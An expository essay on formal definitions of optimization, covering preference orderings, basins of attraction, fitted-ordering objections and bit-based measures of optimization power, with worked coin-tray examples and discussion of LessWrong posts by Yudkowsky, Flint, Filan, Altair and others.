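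That requirement is very restrictive. Marichal and Mesiar note that there are only four order-invariant rules for summarizing two levels on an open interval: return the first, the second, the lower or the higher. If a rule only has to work on one particular scale with k levels, there are k^(k²) possible rules, which is more than four billion for the tray's four levels.

The observer therefore doesn't need a utility function to compare how long systems stay above a threshold. But she has to choose the threshold, and for X and Y that choice determines the result.

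### One-to-one rules

The tests so far have concerned individual trajectories. We can also require that a system never move down from any of its states. If such a system has finitely many states and its update rule is one-to-one, meaning that it never takes two different states to the same state, then the system never moves up either.

To see why, start from any state s and apply the rule f repeatedly. A one-to-one rule on a finite set permutes the states, so the trajectory eventually returns to s. If no step goes down, then s ≼ f(s) ≼ f(f(s)) ≼ … ≼ s. By transitivity f(s) ≼ s, and we already have s ≼ f(s), so s and f(s) are tied. The result depends on the set being finite. On the whole numbers, the rule that takes n to n + 1 is one-to-one and always goes up.

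Machine F is one-to-one, so its rises and falls must balance. It raises the four arrangements with zero or one head and lowers the four with two or three. Machine T's rises and falls don't have to balance because it merges states. Four arrangements lead to HHH in one step, and none lead to TTT.

In classical mechanics, two different states of an isolated system never evolve into the same state if the description includes every particle. For a real tray, T appears to merge arrangements only because a list of heads and tails leaves out the machine, the table and the air. In the full description, the difference between the starting arrangements remains somewhere, for example in slightly different movements of the air molecules.

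Yudkowsky gives a related example in *Measuring Optimization Power*. Suppose a switch will save the world if it is set to 1 and destroy it if it is set to 0, and an operator who cares about the switch doesn't know its current setting. She can force it to 1, but the second law of thermodynamics requires her to put one bit of entropy somewhere else, perhaps by sending into space a photon of waste heat that she doesn't care about.

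We can model this with a one-to-one rule that swaps the switch with a spare bit. The ordering ranks states by the switch alone.

| Switch and spare bit before | After the swap | Effect on the ranking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 and 1 | 1 and 0 | Up |
| 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | None |
| 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | None |
| 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | Down |

If the spare bit starts at 1, the switch always ends at 1 and the spare bit ends with the switch's old setting, so the operator has moved her uncertainty from the switch to the spare bit. The theorem still holds, since the swap lowers the state in the last row, but she avoids that row by using a fresh spare bit. If she cared about both bits equally and ranked states by their total number of 1s, the swap would never raise a state's rank. Yudkowsky likewise concludes that if our preferences didn't separate the things we care about from everything else, the second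 law would prevent us from ever optimizing.

Swapping again with the same spare bit undoes the first swap. More generally, every trajectory under a one-to-one rule on a finite set returns to its start, so no rise is permanent. A claim that such a system climbs therefore has to specify the starting states and the time period, because the system cannot keep climbing forever from every start.

### Starting states and disturbances

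Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) gives "reliably" a more modest meaning. It defines an optimizing system as one that tends to evolve toward a set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set of starting configurations, called the basin of attraction, and that continues to do so if something disturbs it along the way.

One of Flint's examples is a short program that computes the square root of 2. It starts with an estimate of 1 and repeatedly adjusts it slightly in the direction that reduces (x² − 2)², which is lowest when x² = 2. If someone overwrites the estimate while the program is running, the program can still arrive at the square root of 2. Most software would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference. Flint's proposed basin, which includes every number the computer can represent, is too large. If someone overwrites the estimate with −1, the program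 moves toward the negative square root, where the function is equally low. If the new value is 0, the slope is zero and the program stops immediately.

Another example is a team of builders sealed in a chamber with food, materials and a plan for a house. If someone removes a few walls overnight, the builders replace them the next day. A satellite, in contrast, doesn't return to its old orbit after a push.

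In a deterministic system whose state is complete, a disturbance just moves the system to a different state, and the system then behaves as if it had started there. Recovery from a disturbance therefore isn't really a separate requirement. T reaches three heads from all eight arrangements, so it recovers however someone turns the coins, provided it has enough time between disturbances. If someone turned up to two heads to tails after every step, the tray would soon stop reaching three heads.

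But the list of heads and tails doesn't describe the machine, so this argument doesn't cover damage to T itself. Flint describes the same imbalance in a system where a robot makes sure a ball reaches the bottom of a valley. The robot can lift the ball over a barrier that would stop it, so the system withstands more kinds of disturbance than a ball and a valley alone. It is also more fragile in one respect, because changing a single bit in the robot's memory might disable it or make it push the ball uphill. Flint therefore regards optimization as a matter of degree, where systems that withstand more kinds of disturbance optimize more strongly.

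Altair's toolbox *Draft* proposes an experiment in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a fixed rule. Patterns called glider guns repeatedly emit small travelling patterns called gliders. Altair would rank states of the grid by the number of gliders, flip one cell at a time, and count the gliders after 1,000 generations. He hadn't run the experiment, but he expected most flips either to make no difference or to destroy the gun almost completely. If the damage came only from flips in one region, he would say the optimizer is there.

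With an ordering, we can check for each flip whether the grid ends up as high as it would have without the flip. Measuring the gun's overall robustness also requires deciding how much each possible disturbance should count. Counting every flip equally is natural on a grid of identical cells. But in a physical system, Altair notes, changes in a particle's position and momentum have different units, and it may not make sense to compare them.

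Flint's account also needs a limit on time, because a sealed chamber eventually runs out of power, and then the builders, the house and everything else decay into a uniform gas. Flint suggests either assuming an external power source or requiring only that the system tend toward its target up to some time T. Likewise, the operator of the switch can keep resetting it only while she has fresh spare bits.

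### The bottle cap and the liver

Filan (2018), in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, criticizes definitions that say a system optimizes for something if there is much more of it than there would be if the system were absent or behaved randomly. By such a definition, a bottle cap optimizes for water in the bottle, because without the cap much of the water would evaporate or spill. Filan, who credits the example to Abram Demski, thinks the cap is just a rigid object, made by an optimizer that wanted the water to stay inside.

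A definition based on climbing avoids this result. If we rank states by the amount of water in the bottle, a full, capped bottle keeps the same place in the ranking. Flint reaches the same conclusion by noting that the target set is as large as the basin, since the cap keeps water in but cannot bring back a molecule that gets out. To give the cap credit, we would have to compare the bottle with its default behaviour, which is to lose water when uncapped.

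A commenter on Filan's post imagined a superintelligent bottle cap with manufacturing arms, whose goal is to stay on its bottle. It behaves just like an ordinary cap until someone tries to remove it, but it would manage to stay on in a much wider range of circumstances. An observer therefore can't tell the two caps apart by watching a single undisturbed trajectory. She also has to consider what would happen from other starting states, such as the cap lying on the floor.

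Filan finds his other example, the liver, more convincing. His bank balance would be much lower if his liver stopped working, but it seems wrong to say that his liver optimizes his bank balance. Flint replies that the question should be about the whole system. A person who wants to earn money, together with the economy, tends to evolve toward states with a higher balance. Flint compares asking whether the liver does the optimizing to asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. The ordering definition also applies to the whole system, since it depends only on whether the system's state moves up the ordering.

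This answer doesn't give Filan what he wanted, which was a way to detect an optimizer by inspecting an algorithm before running it. He worried that people who train AI systems might produce an optimizer without realizing it. In a later review of his post, he wrote that he knew of no definition that made such detection possible. The climbing test can sometimes identify an optimizer this way, as with T, whose rule obviously adds a head at every step. But for a complicated program, finding out where the trajectories lead may be as hard as running it.

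Comparing a system with its absence can also miss real optimizers. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan uses a type of thought experiment from the philosophy of moral responsibility to construct optimizers that make no difference to the outcome. On the tray, we could add a second copy of T that switches on only if the first fails. Removing the first machine would then not change the outcome, even though it is turning the coins. The climbing test isn't affected, because the tray moves up the ordering either way.

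### From a target set to an ordering

A target set is equivalent to an ordering with two levels, in which every target state ranks above every non-target state. An ordering with more levels gives a series of target sets, one inside another. For the tray, these sets are the arrangements with at least one head, at least two heads, and three heads. T enters each set in turn and never leaves it.

Orderings can also describe goals that have no final target. Flint notes that a bank balance has no upper limit, so a person who wants to earn money has no fixed point to reach. Commenters on his essay discussed the goal of moving as fast as possible, and one came to think that a version based on a preference ordering might work.

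Another participant asked how such a version would deal with a rock in a box in an otherwise empty universe. If someone moves the rock out of the box, it stays where it is put. The reply was that only a constant ranking, in which all states tie, would fit this behaviour, and that it should count as zero optimization. The equivalent target set would be the entire basin. The strict form of the climbing test gives the same result, since a rock that stays where it is put can't rise in any ordering.

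Entropy is a harder case because, if higher entropy ranks higher, nearly every isolated system climbs, including Bagiński's container of gas. Flint says that the universe as a whole is at most an extremely weak optimizing system, because almost all of its possible configurations are close to maximum entropy. An ordering alone can't express this objection that the target is too large. It ranks the mixed gas above the separated gas, but it doesn't measure the size of sets of states.

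Flint's judgements also depend on the target he considers. He says billiard balls bouncing around a table are not an optimizing system, because moving one ball changes where they all come to rest. That is true if the target is one particular final pattern. But if the target is the set of all configurations in which the balls are at rest, the table reaches it from almost any start, even if someone moves a ball along the way. This set is also tiny compared with the set of states in which the balls are moving. If states are ranked by how little kinetic energy the balls have, the table moves up the ordering, much as the probes in the crater do when states are ranked by height. Flint's definition doesn't specify which target to use, just as the ordinal definition doesn't specify an ordering.

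## Testing whether the ordering was fitted after the fact

An observer could watch any system pass through ten different states and then rank each state above the one before it. By that ranking, the system would have climbed at every step, whatever it was doing. If the observer may choose any ordering, every such trajectory seems to count as optimization toward the state where it happened to stop. Altair calls this a paradox in a third *Draft* from March 2023, on detecting optimization, and says that his framework needs an answer to it.

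Decision theorists face a similar objection. Dovetail's *Defining optimization* notes that any sequence of choices maximizes some utility function. The group doesn't think fitted orderings seriously threaten its definitions, but it expects a good definition to clear up the matter.

### How far the objection reaches

The trick works for any trajectory that never returns to an earlier state, but it fails for cycles. Machine F takes the tray from TTT to HHH and back to TTT. If both steps went up, each arrangement would rank above the other, which no ordering allows. The observer can rank the two arrangements equally, but then F never moves up or down.

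She can also fit an ordering to a whole update rule. In a deterministic system with finitely many states, every trajectory ends in a cycle, which may consist of a single state. She ranks states higher the fewer steps remain before the system enters its cycle, which puts all the states on cycles at the top. Each step reduces the number remaining by one, so the system climbs from any starting state until it reaches its cycle.

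For machine T, the number of steps remaining is the number of tails, so this method produces the ordering by heads. Machine C clears most arrangements to tails before it builds a row of heads, so the method ranks HHH first, then HHT, HTT and TTT, with the other four arrangements tied at the bottom. C sometimes moves down in the ordering by heads, but never in this one. Under F, every arrangement lies on a cycle, so all eight tie.

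Adding a clock to the state removes even this exception, because no state then recurs and F climbs forever under an ordering that ranks later states higher. The observer should therefore choose both the states and the ordering before looking at the trajectory.

Altair notes that people who measure optimization usually have a goal in mind, and that people who fear a dangerous optimizer don't fear that it will pursue a random ordering. But this doesn't help with evolution or an unfamiliar machine, where nobody stated a goal in advance.

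### What an ordering costs to describe

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky proposes a test based on minimum message length, a version of Occam's razor. It judges a theory by the length of a message that first states the theory and then uses it to describe the data. Stating what a mind wants and how powerful it is should make the whole message shorter. Otherwise we gain nothing by treating the system as an optimizer.

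T starts with nine coins on a tray, all tails, and passes through ten arrangements. To describe this run to a receiver who already has an alphabetical list of the ten arrangements, a sender only has to specify the order in which they occurred. There are 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders, so specifying one takes log₂(3,628,800), or about 21.8 bits.

The message would be longer if the sender instead transmitted an ordering and added that the tray climbed it. The run ascends in only one of the 3,628,800 strict orderings of these arrangements, so the fitted ordering just repeats the trajectory. Specifying that ordering also takes 21.8 bits, and saying that the tray climbed it takes more.

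"More heads is better" puts the ten arrangements in the same order. Spelling out its 20 characters with a 27-symbol alphabet takes about 95 bits, so the phrase isn't necessarily a shorter description for such a small example. On a tray of a hundred coins, the run has 101 arrangements, and specifying their order takes about 531 bits, while the phrase still takes 95. If the sender and receiver had already agreed on a numbered list of 1,024 common rankings, the phrase would take only 10 bits and would be the shorter description for the smaller tray too. They would need to agree on the list before the run, because otherwise the sender could add the fitted ordering to it.

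Altair reaches the same conclusion using probabilities. A fair coin has a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of landing heads twenty times in a row, while a coin that always lands heads is certain to do so. Twenty heads in a row therefore favour the hypothesis that the coin always lands heads by a factor of about a million, which can outweigh strong initial doubt that such coins exist.

One could also explain a random-looking sequence with a coin that always produces exactly that sequence. Altair answers that the prior probability of such a coin is small enough to cancel the gain from predicting the sequence exactly. There is one such coin for each of the 1,048,576 sequences, so if they are all equally plausible, none can have a prior probability above about one in a million. Likewise, if all strict orderings are equally plausible, the theory that the tray climbs one of them gives each order of the ten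 arrangements a probability of 1 in 3,628,800, the same as pure chance.

### Simple states and simple orderings

Altair uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given string, to find patterns without listing hypotheses by hand. A sequence of coin flips that matches the binary digits of π looks random, but a short program can print it. Altair applies this measure to a system's final state. If that state has a short description, some fairly plausible mechanism was far more likely than chance to produce it. In an unfinished note in his draft, he makes the broader claim that optimization by any computable criterion will show up as a decrease in complexity.

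The claim is roughly right for systems that start in a random state. An arrangement of a hundred coins usually takes about 100 bits to describe, and only one arrangement in 1.8 billion has 80 or more heads. A program can sort all the arrangements from most heads to fewest and pick one by its position in the list. For an arrangement with at least 80 heads, the position takes at most 70 bits, which saves 30 bits, less the length of the sorting program. The same method works for any ordering that a computer can calculate.

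It isn't true for every starting state, however. All tails is as easy to describe as all heads, so T can take the tray through a hundred levels without making its state any simpler. Bagiński's container of gas even becomes harder to describe as it moves up the ordering. Before the gases mix, we can say in a few words which half of the container each molecule is in. Afterwards, this takes about one bit per molecule. Yet "higher entropy is better" is a short ordering, and someone could propose it without having watched this container. To test whether an observer fitted an ordering to a run, we should therefore look at the length of the ordering's description, not the final state's.

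Kolmogorov complexity also depends on the choice of computer, because a program that is short in one language may be long in another. Daniel C's *algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* (2025) cites an argument that the difference is small for realistic computers, and treats the shortest description length as an objective property of a physical state. A small difference matters little when thousands of bits are at stake, but 20 bits is nearly as many as it takes to specify an ordering of ten states. There is also no general method for calculating Kolmogorov complexity, so an observer can produce a short description but usually can't prove that none exists.

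Altair gives a reason to expect real optimizers to have simple targets. If an optimizing part of the system contains a representation of the ordering, that representation must be much smaller than a full state, because the part is included in that state. This argument applies to a computer that counts heads, but not to a crude arm that tips over the first tail it touches.

### Trying new starting states

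An ordering built from a run always fits that run, so new runs provide a better test. In Yudkowsky's account, an observer uses some of her evidence to establish that there is an optimizer, some to infer its target and some to infer its power. These conclusions should then account for the rest of the evidence, explaining more than she used to reach them. He calls the difference an "epistemic profit".

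Suppose the observer has seen T's run on nine coins from all tails. She restarts T with only the rightmost coin showing heads. The tray passes through eight arrangements she hasn't seen and then reaches all heads. "More heads is better" correctly predicts that every step goes up.

The fitted ordering doesn't rank the eight new arrangements. If she inserts them at random, the chance that all heads still ranks highest is 10/18, and the chance that the new arrangements are in the right order is 1 in 8!, or 1 in 40,320. The second run therefore has only a 1 in 72,576 chance of ascending throughout. If she instead ties all the new arrangements at the bottom, T never moves down, but neither does a machine that wanders aimlessly among them before turning all the coins to heads.

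Disturbing a system partway through a run tests the ordering in much the same way. *The ground of optimization* includes recovery from disturbances in its definition. Altair suggests checking whether a process keeps maximizing the same function in other environments.

Testing new starting states won't reveal that an observer has fitted the ordering to the whole update rule. If she ranks arrangements by how few steps C has left, C climbs from every start and after every disturbance. But this ranking depends on the machine, so she would have to rank the same arrangements differently for T, whereas "more heads is better" means the same thing on either tray. So it is reasonable to ask her to state the ordering without referring to the update rule. She could still write out C's ranking as a list, but for a large system the list would be enormous.

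### Whether a mechanical description does better

Yudkowsky adds that there should be no better description that leaves out optimization, as there is for the coin that always lands heads. The LessWrong page *Optimization*, which he last edited in May 2026, contrasts a chess program with a ball rolling down a complicated mountain. The local slope and the ball's momentum are more useful for predicting its path, because they show where it will get stuck in a pit. Someone who assumed the ball was steering around pits to reach the bottom would predict the wrong place.

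This requirement rules out the ordering by steps remaining, which comes from the mechanical rule and can't predict more than that rule does. But it also rules out T, whose rule is very short, and probably the probes in the crater. An observer can propose that lower is better without watching a probe's path, and that ordering predicts which way probes that land elsewhere will travel. The requirement is therefore too strong as a test for fitted orderings, and is better suited to deciding whether an ordering adds anything useful to what an observer already knows.

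Dovetail counts even very simple systems with attractors as examples of optimization, although it acknowledges that they are hardly impressive ones. An attractor is a state or set of states that nearby trajectories tend toward.

### Inferring an ordering from behaviour

When nobody has stated an ordering, an observer may want to infer one. Altair's toolbox *Draft* leaves this problem to future theoretical work, and Dovetail hopes effective methods will, among other things, be able to find a system's target. If the observer can open the machine, Altair suggests looking for an explicitly encoded criterion, sensors, and actuators that respond to them. This might identify the target of a computer that counts heads, but it would reveal little about the crude arm.

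If she can only watch, she can begin by treating each step from one state to another as a sign that the second ranks higher. She then adds whatever comparisons follow by transitivity and ties any states that form a cycle. For T on three coins, watching every possible step gives these comparisons:

| Arrangement | Must rank above |
| --- | --- |
| HHH | All seven others |
| HHT | HTT, THT, TTT |
| HTT | TTT |
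| HTH | TTH |

Of the 40,320 strict orderings of the eight arrangements, 315 satisfy these comparisons and so make T climb at every step from every start. Some of the 315 put THH last, even though it shows two heads. In a random strict ordering, HHH ranks above the other seven arrangements with probability 1/8, HHT ranks above the three below it in the tree of comparisons with probability 1/4, and HTT and HTH each rank above one other arrangement with probability 1/2. Because the comparisons form a tree, these probabilities multiply to 1/128, which gives the count of 315.

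If T turned a randomly chosen tail instead of the leftmost one, the observer would see more kinds of steps, and only 48 strict orderings would remain. She still couldn't tell whether THH ranks above HTT, because no run leads from one to the other. Ranking by number of heads puts THH higher, but she has to choose that ordering for its simplicity. Many more comparisons stay undecided when she sees only part of a system's behaviour. T's run from all tails on nine coins visits ten of the 512 arrangements and gives no information about where the other 502 rank.

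The related forum post *can we infer the search space of a local optimiser* asks whether one can reconstruct the space a system searches from the states it passes through, assuming it moves by local search. It proposes using an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress data and then reconstruct it. If the training fails, the post suggests, the system may not have been a local optimizer, or may not have been taking small steps in an ordinary geometric space. This possibility of failure is useful because a method that found a target in every trajectory would be open to the original objection.

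Inferring a target from typical behaviour can also lead to circular reasoning. In an exchange reproduced in *All of Alex_Altair's Comments + Replies*, the researcher Matt MacDermott imagines a ball that gets stuck in a large hole twice as often as in a medium one and ten times as often as in a small one. He suggests that something like a utility function might express these frequencies, but concedes that it "gets a bit circular" to define the function by what the system typically does and then use it to measure the system's optimization power. An observer who ranked the holes by frequency would find that the ball tends to end up in high-ranking holes, because that is how the ranking was made. She could avoid this circularity by ranking the holes using one set of rolls and testing the ranking on a new set, preferably from different starting points.

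Even a ranking that passes this test has no distances between its levels. The ball's frequencies are in the ratio 10 to 5 to 1, but that doesn't justify using those numbers as the values of the holes. Their squares or logarithms would rank the holes the same way, and the frequencies may reflect only the widths of the holes. T's steps don't reveal distances either, since T would follow the same path however the levels were numbered.

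## Measuring how far up the system has moved

An ordering shows whether a system has moved up, but not how far. The numbers on its levels are arbitrary, so the difference between two of them doesn't measure distance. An observer could instead count the levels between two states, but the count depends on how finely the ordering distinguishes the states in between. On the tray of three coins, all heads is three levels above all tails. If the owner decides to rank arrangements with two heads slightly higher when the heads are neighbours, the gap becomes four levels, although she hasn't changed her mind about all heads or all tails.

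In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky counts states instead of levels. His measure is the fraction of all possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one the system reached. For three heads on the tray, that fraction is one in eight. But counting gives every state the same weight, and nothing in the ordering justifies that. Suppose the observer also records which of four directions the leftmost coin faces, but only when the tray shows three heads. She now has eleven states, four of them at the top, so three heads covers more than a third of the space and looks like an easy target.

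A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), by MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel, gives a more extreme example. A list of outcomes begins with "the laws of physics continue unbroken" and then names a huge number of ways they could break. If outcomes count equally, anything that ranks the first one highest appears to be an extremely powerful optimizer. To prevent this, the observer has to account for how likely each outcome was beforehand.

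### From an ordering to a number of bits

The reference distribution gives each state t a probability p(t), which is the chance of finding the system in t if no optimization were taking place. To score a state s, the observer collects every state that ranks at least as high, including s itself and anything tied with it, and adds up their probabilities:

P(s) = Σ p(t), over all t with s ≼ t

If the states form a continuum, she integrates instead. P(s) is the chance, without optimization, of doing at least as well as s, so a smaller value means a more impressive result.

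These probabilities soon become very small. Yudkowsky gives the example of shuffling a book's letters at random until they form a play at least as good as Shakespeare's, which would take vastly more than a trillion attempts. A logarithm makes such numbers manageable, and there is also a mathematical reason to use one. If two independent achievements have probabilities a and b, the chance of both is ab. For the score of the pair to be the sum of the separate scores, the scoring function g must satisfy g(ab) = g(a) + g(b), and the only functions that do so and increase as the probability shrinks are negative multiples of the logarithm. Letting a probability of 1/2 score one bit fixes the multiple:

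Ω(s) = −log₂ P(s)

Yudkowsky called this number "optimization power", and Altair calls it "absolute optimization". In information theory, it is the surprisal of the event that the state ranks at least as high as s. Each further bit halves the probability of doing as well by chance.

The measure has to count the states above s as well as s itself, because any particular outcome may be improbable. With three fair coins, THT is as rare as HHH, and HHH stands out only because no other arrangement ranks as high. If no two different arrangements could be compared, no arrangement would have any other ranked at least as high as it, so all eight, including TTT, would score 3 bits. If all eight tied, each would score 0.

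The table gives the scores for fair coins and for weighted coins that land heads 90% of the time. Altair also uses the fair-coin example in his *Draft*.

| Heads showing | Chance of doing at least as well, fair coins | Bits | Chance of doing at least as well, weighted coins | Bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 7/8 | 0.19 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.972 | 0.04 |
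| 3 | 1/8 | 3 | 0.729 | 0.46 |

The states and the ordering are the same for both kinds of coin. But weighted coins would land on three heads nearly three times in four without any machine, so reaching that state counts as less than half a bit of optimization.

### From one state to another

A high score doesn't mean that the system has climbed, since the tray may have shown three heads from the start. Altair therefore defines relative optimization as the difference between the scores of a later state t and an earlier state s:

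Ω(t | s) = Ω(t) − Ω(s)

On the fair tray, going from one head to three amounts to 3 − 0.19 = 2.81 bits. The vertical bar is meant to resemble the notation for conditional probability, which gives the same number. Seven arrangements have at least one head, and one of those seven has three, so a random arrangement that ranks at least as high as the start has a 1/7 chance of ranking as high as the finish, and −log₂(1/7) is 2.81.

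The gain is zero when the system stays in place and negative when it moves down the ranking. The gains along a trajectory add up to the difference in bits between its start and end, so the total doesn't depend on the path between them. Starting from TTT, machine F gains 3 bits at its first step and loses them at the next. Machine T gains 0.19, then 0.81, then 2 bits.

T's gains are even more uneven on a tray with more coins. With a hundred fair coins, starting from all tails, T's first fifty turns add a total of 0.89 bits, and the last fifty add 99.1. The first fifty add so little because an untouched tray would probably show about fifty heads anyway.

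These differences come entirely from the reference distribution, since the ordering itself has no distances. They measure how rare each level is, not how much better it is. A comment on *How to measure optimisation power* gives the example of a problem in which half of all solutions have a value of at least 0.99 out of 1, so a hundred extra bits add almost nothing to the value.

The system can also move up the ordering without raising its score. If the coins were certain to land heads, the reference distribution would put all its probability on HHH, and every arrangement would score 0 bits. T would still raise the tray through three levels, but the score would stay at 0. A rise in the ordering increases the score only if the reference distribution gives some probability to the levels the system leaves behind.

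### Choosing the reference distribution

Altair advises treating all states as equally likely when one knows nothing about the system. If one knows something, he recommends the maximum entropy distribution, the most evenly spread distribution that fits the known facts. Which facts to count as known depends on what one wants to measure.

This explains why the planet in his crater example has a foggy atmosphere. An observer who can't see the ground would expect a probe to stay roughly where it lands, so a long roll to the bottom of a crater would be surprising. Once she has a map of the craters, she expects probes to roll downhill, and measured against that expectation they hardly optimize at all.

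For the rocket, Altair offers several ways to assign probabilities. The observer could treat the samples as equally likely to be anywhere in the region of space that contains both planets. Or she could spread the probability over all outcomes that release as much energy as the fuel does. She could also consider only the orbits that have this energy and pass through the launch site. In general, the more she assumes, the less surprising it is when the samples reach Earth. Altair concludes that there is not always an objective way to measure optimization.

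Even the size of the space is often a choice. One critic of Yudkowsky's post considered a search for a program that compresses the human genome. Searching programs of up to ten gigabytes is probably no harder than searching those of up to one gigabyte, because a sensible search starts with the short ones. But if all programs are equally likely, the larger space adds billions of bits to the score of any program that fits in the smaller one. The critic took this as a reason to reject the measure, and it is at least a reason not to use equal probabilities for a space whose boundary is arbitrary.

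### What leaves the score unchanged

The formula uses only the ordering and the reference distribution, so three heads in three fair coin flips score 3 bits however the observer labels the levels. The score therefore depends on the size of the probabilities, but only on the order of the states and not on how much better one is than another.

Irrelevant detail doesn't change the score either, provided the observer divides probabilities along with states. If she again distinguishes four directions for the leftmost coin when the tray shows three heads, the four new states share the old probability of 1/8, so each still scores 3 bits. A finer ordering can change a state's score, but only if it breaks a tie involving that state. If the owner ranks two neighbouring heads above two separated ones, HHT rises from 1 bit to 1.42, while HTH stays at 1 bit and HHH at 3.

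The score is usually finite even when the states form a continuum. A reader of Altair's draft asked about events that have probability zero but can still happen, such as drawing one particular number between 0 and 1. Altair replied that the score uses the probability of drawing any number at least as good as the one drawn, which is normally positive. The score is infinitely many bits only when the best number is drawn, and he thinks this is right because that draw would be infinitely surprising.

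### Where zero lies

Most people would expect a random result to score zero on average, but it doesn't. On the fair tray, a random toss averages

(1/8 × 3) + (3/8 × 1) + (3/8 × 0.19) + (1/8 × 0) = 0.82 bits.

On a continuum without ties, the average score is 1/ln 2, or about 1.44 bits, whatever the ordering. It is positive because the lowest level scores 0 and every other level scores more. *Optimisation Measures*, the follow-up by MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel, averages the bits over an action's possible outcomes, and so also ranks lotteries. The paper notes that this average is zero only when the worst outcome is certain.

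Altair was not entirely happy with this, because he felt that an average state should score zero and the worst state less than zero. He compared absolute optimization to voltage, which has meaning only as a difference between two points, although engineers call some point zero for convenience. Subtracting 0.82 from every score on the tray would satisfy his intuition. Three heads would then score 2.18 bits and no heads −0.82. Relative optimization would not change, because the constant cancels.

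### Scoring two systems together

Whether the logarithm makes the scores of independent achievements add up, as intended, depends on how the observer ranks pairs of achievements. Suppose two trays of fair coins each show two heads, which is worth 1 bit per tray. If "at least as good" means at least two heads on both trays, the chance of doing as well is 1/2 × 1/2, and the pair scores 2 bits.

If she ranks the pair by its total number of heads, she has to count every way of getting at least four heads from six coins. That is 22 of the 64 arrangements, so the score is only 1.54 bits. The extra arrangements include those with three heads on one tray and one on the other, which have the same total but do worse on one of the trays.

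Comparing the trays separately keeps the bits additive but leaves some pairs incomparable. Two heads on each tray score 2 bits, while three heads on one tray and one on the other score 3.19, yet neither pair is at least as good as the other on both trays. On a complete ordering such as total heads, the two pairs tie at 1.54 bits. An observer who adds the bits of separate systems has therefore switched to a partial ordering, perhaps without noticing. *Optimisation Measures* mentions additivity as a natural requirement but leaves open how to formulate it.

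Additivity causes another difficulty when the same machine works repeatedly. One of Yudkowsky's readers imagined a robot that solves a puzzle with eight equally likely states and scores 3 bits by reaching the best one. If someone scrambles the puzzle and the robot solves it again, its total is 6 bits. The reader found it strange to say that the robot had become more powerful. The total is a reasonable measure of how much the robot has done, but measuring how good it is requires dividing the total by the number of puzzles.

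### Subtracting what would have happened by default

Some systems drift up or down an ordering without help. In his toolbox *Draft*, Altair accounts for this with counterfactual optimization, which subtracts an average default from a system's own gain. The observer chooses a set X of starting states, follows each of them for the same time t, and averages their relative optimization. If fᵗ(s) is the state that s leads to after time t, then

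counterfactual optimization = Ω(fᵗ(s) | s) − the average of Ω(fᵗ(r) | r) over all r in X.

Suppose we score the amount of water in a bottle by quarters, all equally likely. The top quarter is worth 2 bits, the next 1 bit, and the lowest 0. A full bottle with its cap on is still full after a month, so its relative optimization is 0. Of the full bottles left uncapped, suppose half lost enough water to fall one quarter, and someone knocked over the other half and emptied them. Their relative optimization averages −1.5 bits, so the capped bottle has a counterfactual optimization of 1.5 bits.

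Altair thought such measures would make discussion of bottle caps as optimizers more precise. A reader objected that a cap doesn't qualify as an optimizer because it isn't robust to changes in its surroundings. That seems right, but the 1.5 bits do measure how much difference the cap made in these particular circumstances.

The result depends heavily on X. If the observer had put all eight arrangements of the fair tray into X with the machine T attached, T would have averaged 2.18 bits after three steps. Its counterfactual optimization would be 0.82 bits from TTT and −2.18 from HHH, and would average zero over all starts, because she would be comparing T only with itself. To credit T with any optimization overall, she needs a set of trays without the machine.

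The reference distribution could instead change over time, which Altair allows. The observer could score the full bottle after a month against where uncapped bottles have ended up by then. Altair left himself a reminder to show that his subtraction is equivalent to updating the distribution, but in general it isn't. None of the uncapped bottles is still in the top quarter, so a full bottle scores infinitely many bits under the updated distribution instead of 1.5.

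### Bits per unit of time

Relative optimization does not depend on how long a climb takes. T needs three steps to gain the 3 bits that F gains in one. Altair proposes reserving the word "power" for bits per unit of time, by analogy with physical power, which is energy per unit of time. This conflicts with Yudkowsky's use of "optimization power" for the bits themselves, so readers have to check which meaning a writer intends.

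From TTT, T has a power of 1 bit per step over three steps, but only half a bit per step over six, because it rises no further after the third step. F's power from TTT is 3 bits per step over one step and zero over two. An observer comparing machines by power therefore has to choose a period, just as she had to choose an end time when she compared their levels.

When MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Measuring Optimization Power*, reopened Yudkowsky's post for discussion, Richard Kennaway asked whether the measure shouldn't be a rate. He saw a drawback himself, since a rate is proportional to clock speed and running a desk calculator a billion times faster wouldn't make it intelligent. But if power measures how quickly a system moves up the ordering, a faster machine ought to score higher, so his example shows only that such a rate doesn't measure intelligence.

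### The observer's knowledge

In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Garrett Baker objected to measuring optimization by how narrow the target is. He argued that the more someone knows about how an agent works, the less its success will surprise her, and so the less optimized its results will seem. Because a programmer who writes an optimization algorithm knows where it will end up, Baker suggested, the algorithm would no longer count as one on this measure.

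Altair answered that the surprise is conditional. The observer works out how surprised she would be if no optimization process were present, and she can do this even when she is certain that one is. Baker compared this approach to defining an atom by how well the hypothesis "an atom is happening" predicts the world, and doubted that anyone could build an atomic theory on that. Altair replied that the number of bits measures optimization but doesn't define it, just as objects have length but "object" doesn't mean "a thing that has length". Optimization is the rise up the ordering, and the bits measure how much of it there was.

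In MacDermott's example, he has built a robot that tidies rooms, and he believes that a room has a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy without it. With the robot, the room ends up tidy, so the robot scores 11 bits. Knowing exactly how the robot works would not change the score, because the probability is for a room without the robot. The score would rise if he became more confident that such a room would stay untidy.

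Another participant replied that the measure still depends on somebody's beliefs, because only one of the two outcomes actually happens and the room without the robot exists in MacDermott's imagination. MacDermott suggested a controlled experiment for anyone who dislikes imaginary worlds. They could set up the messy room and record what happens with the robot, then set up the same room again and record what happens without it.

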